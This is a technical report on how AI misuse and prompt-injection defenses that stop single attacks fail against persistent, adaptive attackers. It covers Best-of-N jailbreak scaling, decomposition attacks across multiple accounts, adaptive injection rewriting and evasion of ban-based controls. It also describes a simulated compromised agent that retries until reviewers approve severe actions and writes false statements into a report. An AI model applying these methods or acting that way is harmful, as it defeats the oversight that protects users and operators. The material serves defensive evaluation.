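# AI Defenses That Stop a Single Attack but Fail Against a Persistent Attacker

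## What changes when an attacker can try again

Developers usually test an AI model's defenses against misuse and manipulation by running a set of attacks and counting how many get through. That count fairly describes how well the defenses work against someone who tries once and leaves. A persistent attacker keeps trying, and may learn from failures, change identity or accumulate partial gains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated actors who continuously test the safeguards on its Claude models.

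Suppose a company adds a filter to its model. The filter is a classifier, separate from the model's own refusals, that blocks harmful requests or answers. It lets through 1 in 100 harmful attempts, where an attempt is one try that the defense can stop or let through. Someone who makes one attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400, even though the filter works equally well on every attempt.

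The arithmetic runs through the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01 and N = 90, the chance that all 90 attempts fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40. For small p, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.7/p attempts, and a 95% chance after roughly 3/p. A filter that lets through 1 in 1,000 attempts instead of 1 in 100 therefore raises the number needed for a 50% chance from 69 to about 690. A script can send that many in an afternoon if nothing limits it.

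The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ASR@1, the share of targets on which one attempt succeeds, from ASR@N, the share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The gap can be large. In a test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with its extra detection layer switched on, only 0.39% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 11 of the 40 scenarios. The 0.39% figure is close to a one-shot guarantee, which is a bound on what a single attempt (or a single fixed batch of poisoned data) can achieve. A reader who sees only that figure could easily mistake it for the success rate of the whole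 campaign.

### The defenses, and what each one bounds

The most basic defense is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a user help the safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever finds one can reuse it. Separate filters check the request, the model's answer or both. When the model acts as an agent, reading web pages or email and using tools, filters also look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in what the model reads to turn it against its user. Refusals and filters are mostly stateless, meaning they judge each request alone, and they limit only the chance that a single input gets through.

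A company can lower that chance by making the filter stricter, but the defense then refuses more legitimate requests. These false blocks can be frequent. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to spot prompt injections in web pages, and the best scorer, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector that they trained for the job wrongly flagged 1 to 7%, which is still a lot of pages for a product that reads the web all day.

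Rate limits cap how many requests one account can send in a given period. With a limit of 100 requests a day, an attacker facing the 1-in-100 filter still has a 63% chance of at least one success on the first day, and the limit resets the next day. Companies also ban accounts that they catch, which ends the attempts from those accounts.

Cross-account monitoring tries to link related requests that come from different accounts. It is a stateful defense, meaning that it uses earlier requests as well as the current one. It covers only the requests it manages to link, so an account it fails to link to the others looks like a new customer.

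Data poisoning means planting training examples that make the trained model misbehave. Defenses against it either remove suspicious examples or train the model in a way that limits how much a few of them can do. Some come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget (say, 50 altered examples) can change a result, but the proof covers only one dataset. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs too far from it. They limit the size of a single departure from whatever counts as normal at the time.

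*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) sorts existing safeguards into controls on training data, model outputs and user access, and objects that all of them rest on assumptions about the attacker's resources and capabilities. The same objection applies to the defenses in this inventory, which often assume that the attacker is limited to one input, one day, one account or one dataset. A defense's guarantee may be sound within that limit, but the attacker can get around it by using more than one.

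### Four ways persistence helps

The simplest way to try again is to repeat the same request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it later. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, their strictest automated judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, it found at least one success for half of the requests. More answers also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. An informal reading by hand put the figure near 42%, while a cruder check that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent.

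An attacker who can try again can use feedback from one attempt to choose the next. Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from an attempt, which at minimum is whether the defense blocked it. A static attack is fixed in advance and ignores feedback, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defense. Chen and colleagues took injections found on real web pages and replayed them against seven browser agents, where they succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacking model could study each failure and rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. That experiment generously let the attacker examine how the agent had behaved, but an attacker can succeed with much less feedback. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who saw only "allow" or "block"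 reached 99.4% success by favoring the styles of request that had passed before, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed style. Static attacks can also fail in large numbers against the same models that adaptive attacks break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), fixed disguises worked at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 tries per model, and nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that reworded the prompt after a refusal.

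When an attacker can accumulate answers, no single attempt has to produce the harmful result. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get working software exploits out of Claude Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers asked only for defensive or educational pieces and never revealed the target. Requests that stated the objective triggered the safeguards. Four of the ten sessions ended in a working exploit, and in each of those a second, weaker model supplied the critical last steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own, so the case is better evidence of how splitting works than of how much harm it did.

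The data defenses have the same weakness. A certificate against 50 poisoned examples gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds 20 a month for a year, if the company keeps training on old and new data together. An anomaly detector that raises an alarm when traffic rises 10% from one week to the next misses growth of 5% a week, which increases traffic more than twelvefold in a year.

Finally, an attacker can return under a new identity, since a ban often takes away little more than an account. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it banned the accounts and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes sense only because banned users can otherwise open new accounts. Sun and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with three accounts that ask for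 pieces A, B and C of a task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers outside the service, and the service's log can be identical in both cases. A defense that relies only on the log must then treat the strangers and the attacker alike.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies only to simple repetition, because it assumes that p is fixed and that attempts are independent. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the same 1% illustration, caution that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

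The browser-agent results show that the formula can greatly underestimate or overestimate an attacker's success. Replayed injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts about 27% after 64 independent draws, but the adaptive attacker reached 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the replay rate was 2.05%, for which the formula predicts 73% after 64 draws, but the adaptive attacker reached only 31%. An average rate can combine a few easy tasks with many hard ones, and more draws do little on the hard ones. The formula therefore doesn't give a reliable worst case or best case when applied to an average rate.

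Independence between attempts is also a strong assumption. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which prices attacks on different models, compares a model that has ten independent weaknesses with a model that has one weakness reachable through ten wordings. The two may look equally exposed in a list of successful prompts. But if an attacker's first few wordings fail against the second model, the rest will probably fail too, so ten attempts are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

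Accumulation needs a different formula, because the attacker must obtain every piece. Sun and colleagues give one for an attacker who has found the best way to ask for each piece and may try R times per piece. If r_i is the chance that the service releases piece i on one try, then:

P(all pieces) = ∏ [1 − (1 − r_i)^R]

The 91 test tasks needed about four pieces each. If each of four pieces passes half the time, the attacker completes the task 6% of the time with one try per piece and 88% of the time with five. Switching to a new identity doesn't change p or r_i, but it removes the limit that a ban or quota was supposed to set on N and R.

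### When another try gains nothing

Retrying can help an attacker only if the chance of success is above zero. In the product above, one piece with r_i = 0 keeps the whole product at zero however large R becomes. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows that an automated attacker can become almost certain to succeed against a defense that detects and blocks attacks, provided that the chance of finding a working prompt does not fade as the search continues.

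A company can reduce an attacker's success rate to zero where it can forbid an action outright. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) placed a small rule-based program between an agent and its tools to check each proposed action against what the user's request authorizes. In their simulation, a fully compromised model tried every attack in the library and never got a severe action past the program. Against a stack of prompt-level defenses, the attack success rate rose from 7% on a single attempt to 100% within 25. The 100% figure depends partly on an assumption that such defenses weaken with each attempt, and the trials with real models used only static attacks. Even with the rule-based program, the compromised model got some unauthorized action through in 23% of episodes, mostly low-severity ones such as writing a false statement into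 a report it had permission to write. Reaching zero can also harm customers who want the same thing as attackers, since Sun and colleagues find that always refusing a piece an attacker needs means refusing it to ordinary users who ask for it in the same way.

Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. The same simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues included human reviewers working without a rule-based program to screen requests first. Even a tireless reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests let a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes, because the compromised model kept asking. Automatically denying requests after a fixed number limited this risk again. By the formula, at least one bad request gets past such a reviewer 27% of the time with three attempts and 93% of the time with 25.

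How much a cap on attempts helps depends on the defense behind it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 5%, but at 30% per attempt it is 83%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found this pattern with an automated attack on open models. After ten attempts per goal, the attack had succeeded on every goal against the small Qwen3-8B and on 96% against Llama 3.1 70B, so a cap of ten would have protected neither, though tighter limits did help the stronger models. Attackers outside the laboratory may also face an informal cap. Anthropic calls its own 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers do not know the deployment they face and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is plausible for an attacker with only one account to lose, but less so for one with many.

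The remaining case is a defense that changes faster than the attacker learns. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models the contest in turns. At each turn, the defense covers some of the possible attacks, and the attacker can use the rest. Repair helps to the extent that it covers what the attacker would have tried next. The speed of repair matters a good deal. If the attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and halves after every attempt, the total chance stays below 2% however many times the attacker tries, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%. If the chance falls more slowly, to 1% divided by the number of the attempt, the total approaches 100%, but it is only about 13% after a million attempts. A proof that a defense fails given unlimited attempts may therefore be of little use in predicting the result of any campaign that a real attacker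 could carry out.

### Quantities that describe persistence

The claim that a defense "resists persistent attack" has no definite meaning unless it specifies how persistent the attacker is. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. It needs to specify six things, with figures or at least plain descriptions.

- Attempts: how many, and whether the number applies to each target, each account or the whole campaign. The 200 attempts in Anthropic's test were per scenario, or 8,000 in all.
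- Feedback: anything from a bare "allow" or "block" to a full view of what the agent did. Error messages and response times count too.
- Identities: how many accounts the attacker can use without the service connecting them, and what each new one costs.
- Time: how long the campaign lasts, how often quotas reset, and how many repairs or retrained models fall within it.
- Money: *TRACE* (2026) computes the expected cost of a success as the average effort per target divided by the success rate. At two cents an attempt, the 1-in-100 filter costs an attacker $2 per success on average. *AI Security Leaderboard* prices the search for a universal jailbreak instead, with an attacker who saves money by screening each candidate on a few samples first. That cost falls once, and later uses are cheap.
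- Carry-over: what survives a failed try. It may be nothing, or knowledge of which wording passed, or pieces of the task already in hand, or poisoned examples that stay in the dataset.

Researchers count an attacker's resources in different ways. Sun and colleagues count everything the attacker uses over a campaign, including retries, identities, padding requests, tokens and computation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which covers attackers who train a copy of a model from its answers, sets separate budgets for queries and distinct prompts. It describes separately what the attacker can observe, and it does not count computation on the attacker's own machines. The same defense may therefore seem to take many resources to break under the first method and few under the second.

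Carry-over is the easiest of the six to forget, because a test harness that starts every attempt from scratch eliminates it, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic built one test that includes it. The attacking model gets 400 calls to the defended model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to a point before the block and continue with everything it had gained by then.

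## Estimating the chance of a breach over many attempts

Once a threat model states how many attempts the attacker can make, testers have to estimate the attack success rate at that number. Measuring it directly soon takes too much work. Making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for example, produces 1.59 million answers that a person or another model has to judge. Testers therefore make perhaps 100 attempts per request and extrapolate. The methods below assume that the attacker repeats a request or varies it at random, and is never banned. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can usually succeed more often.

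### Why an average success rate is not enough

In OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on an average of 3.77% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If every test environment is equally vulnerable, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. If 3.77% of the environments fail every time and the rest never fail, 100 attempts on each will breach only 3.77% of them.

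For simple repetition, putting an average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N always gives too high an answer when targets differ. A tester with separate records for each target can apply the formula to each one and average the results, but this tends to give too low an answer. For example, a target that breaks once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of withstanding 100, in which case the tester would estimate its rate as zero and predict that it will never be breached.

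### The SABER estimate

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard example of a persistent attack that doesn't learn from earlier attempts. The attacker makes random surface changes to a refused request and resends it until one version works. As Feng and colleagues recount, success plotted against the number of attempts fell close to a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales, so a tester could extend the line to estimate success over more attempts. But the slope varied with the attack, the model and the judge, and nobody knew it in advance.

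Feng and colleagues derive the slope from the way vulnerability varies between targets. They call their method SABER, for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk. Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular target. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. All N attempts on a target fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives:

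1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) does not depend on N. The power of N has a fairly simple origin. After N attempts, the targets still standing are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Close to zero, a Beta distribution puts a share of targets proportional to (1/N)^α below that line. A small α therefore means many very hard targets and slow growth in the attacker's success. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe small α as the fast case, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

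Dividing the approximation at N by the same approximation at a smaller number n removes C:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

A tester can then work as follows.

1. Choose targets that represent the harm in question and make n attempts on each.
2. Check that the attempts really differ from one another.
3. Count the successes on each target, and find the α and β that make those counts most probable.
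4. Put α and the measured ASR@n into the formula.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a mistake in their own experiments. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so they had one attempt copied 100 times. They reran everything with the randomness on and now recommend counting the distinct responses per target. A low count calls for a closer look, but it may not mean a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

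Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. SABER's mean error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the target-by-target method, which treats each observed rate as exact. SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% where the measured rate was 88.6%. Cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised its mean error only from about 1.7 points to 2.9.

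### A worked example

Suppose a test with 100 attempts per target breaks 20% of the targets, and the fitted α is 0.3. A campaign of 10,000 attempts per target is 100 times longer. The share of unbroken targets falls from 80% to 0.8 × 100^(−0.3), which is 0.8 × 0.25, or about 20%, so ASR@10,000 is about 80%.

If all the targets were equally vulnerable, a 20% success rate at 100 attempts would imply a 0.22% chance per attempt, and 10,000 attempts would break practically every target. At 1,000 attempts, the estimated success rate would already be 89%, compared with 60% under SABER.

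The estimate is only moderately sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the estimate at 10,000 attempts from 75% to 84%. Testing only a few targets also adds uncertainty. If 8 of 40 targets broke, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 36%. I would worry more about which targets were tested.

The fitted α describes a particular combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Feng and colleagues caution that it may change if the requests change.

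### When attacks and defenses change rank

An attack that is less likely than another to succeed on a single attempt can be more likely to succeed over many. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes succeeded less often on one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate. After 1,000, they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

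An attack that succeeds more often on one attempt can succeed less often over many. Suppose attack A works half the time on 20% of targets and never on the others, while attack B works 1% of the time on every target. On one attempt, A succeeds on 10% of targets and B on 1%. With more attempts, A can never succeed on more than 20% of targets, but B passes that level at the 23rd attempt. A company that ranks attacks by their success rate on a single attempt and fixes only the top few would miss B.

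Unequal budgets can also produce a misleading ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story attack only one, but it trailed by 50 points when both could generate at most five. The change also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the budget may not account for the whole reversal.

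A defense that does better on single attempts can also lose its advantage over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, which asks the model to assess a request before answering it, on Gemma 2 9B. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%, so the classifier appeared to leak about 20 times as often. But after 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful behaviors, SAGE had failed on 12 behaviors and the classifier on 10, a difference too small to rank them. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's weakness to the model randomly sampling its verdict, which gives the attacker a new verdict with every attempt.

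### Disputes about the hardest targets

The success rate of a long campaign depends on the hardest targets, and a short test reveals little about them. SABER counts the targets that never broke in 100 attempts, but it infers their difficulty from the curve it fits to all the targets. It also assumes that every target has some chance of breaking, so its estimate always climbs toward 100% as attempts increase. If a tenth of the targets were unbreakable, the real success rate would level off at 90%, and 100 attempts per target would not be enough to show it.

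Dropping the unbroken targets is worse. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) keeps them in the calculation as targets with a known minimum difficulty but no known maximum. Leaving out the requests that were too hard to fit individually made the typical success rate per attempt against Llama 3.1 8B appear to double, from about 6% to 13%.

Biroli mainly objects that α is not constant. In an experiment with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli assumes instead that the logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a bell curve across targets. This implies fewer extremely hard targets than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker's success grows faster late in the campaign. When extrapolated to 10,000 attempts, Biroli's curve was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in predicting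 the share of surviving targets. The Beta curve was off by a factor of about 1.7 on a 3-billion-parameter model and almost 2 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

This disagreement matters little in practice on the smaller model, because the curves separate only after fewer than 1 target in 1,000 survives. On the larger model they separate within a few hundred attempts. A fixed exponent understates the attacker's eventual success, so a defender who relies on it will underestimate the risk. In the worked example, if α doubled to 0.6 after the first 1,000 attempts, ASR@10,000 would be about 90% instead of 80%. Feng and colleagues' predictions were also too low in nine of their twelve combinations, usually by less than 3 points.

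Biroli's evidence comes only from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments add noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A smaller check that changed the text itself supported the same structure.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more abrupt departure from the power law. Under a strong attack, they find that the chance of total failure after k attempts follows:

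1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The first factor that varies with k is the same power law as before, with ν in place of α. The second is exponential, and it appears when the attack gives even the safest target a minimum chance of breaking on each attempt. A minimum of 0.1% reduces the surviving share by about 10% over 100 attempts, but by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the shift from power law to exponential on Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law under attack.

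Biroli replies that a finite list of requests can produce the same crossover. After enough attempts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the hardest request on the list. The chance that all N attempts at one request fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. In Biroli's data, the crossover came later when the list was longer, as it should if this explanation is right.

The reply is convincing for Biroli's own data but doesn't settle the matter, because Halder and colleagues saw the crossover when they added specially optimized text to the prompts, and Biroli's model does not cover such attacks. The result for the stronger model fits both explanations, since its hardest requests would take longer to break. The cause of the exponential fall matters when a developer uses a fixed list of scenarios to estimate the risk from requests that nobody tested. It hardly matters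 for a claim about the list itself, where the fall is real whatever the cause.

### What zero successes prove

Even when every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate can still be substantial. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. At that rate, n attempts would all fail 5% of the time. For 200 failed attempts, the limit is about 1.5%, and at that rate another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

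To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester needs to make about 58 × N attempts with no successes. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 test attempts.

The limit also depends on what the tester counts. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in 129 environments with ten attempts in each. Pooling all 1,290 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the average success rate per attempt. Counting environments instead gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar environments that would be breached within ten attempts. For any single environment, ten failed attacks are compatible with a success rate per attempt as high as 26%. These figures treat the environments as a random sample, although Anthropic selected them.

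These limits don't apply to a different attack, because the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons before acting, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% attack success rate on an early version of Anthropic's computer-use test, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, a security testing firm. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the new attacker broke the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

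### When the attacker needs more than one success

Some attackers need more than one success, for instance because their project takes many answers. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the number of successes in N attempts follows a binomial distribution. With p = 1% and 400 attempts, there is a 98% chance of at least one success, about a 37% chance of at least five, and under a 1% chance of at least ten. An attacker needs about 970 attempts for an even chance of at least ten successes, compared with 69 for at least one.

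This protection largely disappears if the attacker can reuse what worked. Suppose the first successful prompt works half the time when resent. Nine more successes then take about 18 attempts on average, instead of 900. A tester should therefore resend successful prompts before assuming that repeated success is hard.

Resending an attack to estimate its success rate requires separating inconsistency in the model's responses from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that measured success rates were 12 to 24 points lower when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The difference disappeared when they removed the randomness from the automated judge. It was therefore caused by the judge's inconsistent verdicts and doesn't show that attackers would struggle to repeat their successes.

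A judge's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1 answer in 1,000, a safe target has a 63% chance of appearing broken after 1,000 attempts. Real judges can be much less accurate. In a human check of answers from one small model, Biroli found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for missing refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a stricter judge. In many of the supposed successes against Vicuna, the model merely translated the request back into English. Extrapolating from such data could greatly overstate the harm, even if the curve fit the data perfectly.

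### Figures that developers publish

Anthropic's system cards give some results by number of attempts, so single attempts can be compared with campaigns. The table below uses results with extended thinking from the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). "Probes" are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The last column, calculated for this report, applies the simple formula to the rate per attempt, as if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

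| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once | If equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | about 100% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7% | 57.1% | about 100% |
| Computer use, Opus 5, no safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Computer use, Opus 5, with probes | 200 | 0.25% | 7% (1 of 14) | 39% |
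| Coding, Opus 5, no safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 33% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Coding, Opus 5, with probes | 200 | 0.18% | 10% (4 of 40) | 30% |
| Browser, Opus 5, no safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 9% (11 of 129) | 31% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

In every row, the simple formula overestimates the number of broken scenarios. The computer-use result for Opus 5 is an extreme case. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all from one scenario. That scenario broke on about 1 attempt in 13, while the other 13 scenarios did not break in 200 attempts each. The probes halved the success rate per attempt, but the one vulnerable scenario still broke.

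For Opus 4.6, the safeguards cut the attack success rate on a single attempt by almost half, but the rate within 200 attempts fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios listed in the later card. With so few scenarios, a 95% interval for the 57.1% figure runs from about 29% to 82%. The scenarios were also simplified, and Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments.

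Small counts can also produce odd results. In the coding test, adding probes to Claude Mythos 5 lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, yet the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

The Gray Swan benchmark allows cautious comparisons between companies. Across 28 scenarios, it replays 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. The attacks are fixed in advance, so the 2.0% rate is weak evidence about how Opus 5 would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's models also ran without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

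Scoring rules can shift such results considerably. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 card lists a 16.5% failure rate for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, after corrections to grading errors in that benchmark and with only instructions hidden in outside content included.

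### Measuring cost

For an attacker who pays for each attempt, the useful figure may be the price of reaching a given success rate. Rearranging the SABER formula gives the number of attempts per target needed to reach a rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the worked example, where ASR@100 is 20% and α is 0.3, reaching a 95% success rate takes about 1 million attempts per target. At two cents an attempt, that costs about $20,000 for each target not breached sooner. If α were 0.6, reaching that rate would take about 10,000 attempts, or $200. Feng and colleagues checked the formula on three combinations of attack, model and judge, using 200 attempts per request. The formula gave 466, 382 and 197 as the number of attempts needed to reach 95%, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

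An attacker who will accept any target can pay much less per success than one who needs a particular target. In the same example, an attacker who gives up on each target after 100 attempts breaks one in five, so each success takes at most 500 attempts on average, or $10. An attacker who continues to 10,000 attempts if necessary breaks four in five, but each success takes about 3,600 attempts on average, or roughly $70. A developer who publishes a single cost per breach should therefore state which kind of attacker it applies to.

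The average number of attempts needed to break a target is a poor summary because a few nearly unbreakable targets can dominate it. Under the Beta model, the average is infinite when α is 1 or less, as Feng and colleagues often find. Zhang and colleagues instead report the median number of queries to the first success, which separates attacks that have similar success rates after many attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B without a defense, a structural disguise broke 95% of behaviors within 100 attempts and random text changes broke 89%. But across their three main models, the disguise typically needed fewer than two queries, while the random changes needed between 11 and 25.

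Their median query count leaves out behaviors that no attack elicited, so it has to appear alongside the share that were elicited. Otherwise, a defense could block most behaviors completely and still look easy to break, because the median would cover only the easy ones. Query counts also omit the helper models and long optimizations that, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, add to the resources some attacks need.

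## Testing jailbreak and injection filters against attackers who learn

The methods for extrapolating from a short test assume that an attacker's chance of success on a given target stays the same from one attempt to the next. If the attacker learns, that chance can change abruptly. The first thousand attempts may have almost no chance of success, until one of them reveals something about the filter that makes the next hundred much more likely to succeed. A tester can't predict from a sample of early failures when this will happen. To find out how long the search takes, the tester has to run it in full with an attacker who is trying to get past the filter.

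### Choosing the attacker

The result of such a test depends heavily on what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can inspect its internal calculations. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the numerical scores behind each output. At the lowest level, which most customers of a hosted model have, the attacker sees only the final answer or verdict.

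Attackers benefit from knowing how a defense works as well as from having access to it. MELON, a defense that Nasr and colleagues tested, looks for prompt injections by running an agent a second time with a different instruction and comparing its actions in the two runs. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Security testers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, since its design is hard to keep secret for long.

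Testers sometimes get more feedback than any real attacker would. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor model, and they saw the filters' verdicts in real time. This is a sensible way to find flaws before a launch, but the hours the testers needed are a poor estimate of the hours a customer would need.

An attacker's skill is harder to specify than access or feedback, but it can matter as much. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 combinations guided by experts. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert set contained 385 against Grok and 231 against Gemini. An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak against Grok and 26 times as likely against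 Gemini. The experts mostly succeeded in the same domains as random search, so a low-effort random test may show where a filter is weak but greatly understate how weak it is.

### Measuring effort to the first breach

Before counting breaches, the tester has to decide what qualifies as one. A jailbreak that gets past a filter by distorting the request may also make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for two attacks on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected performance. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Counting these jailbreaks as equal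 would mislead readers about the danger.

A learning attacker may also learn to exploit an automated judge's mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

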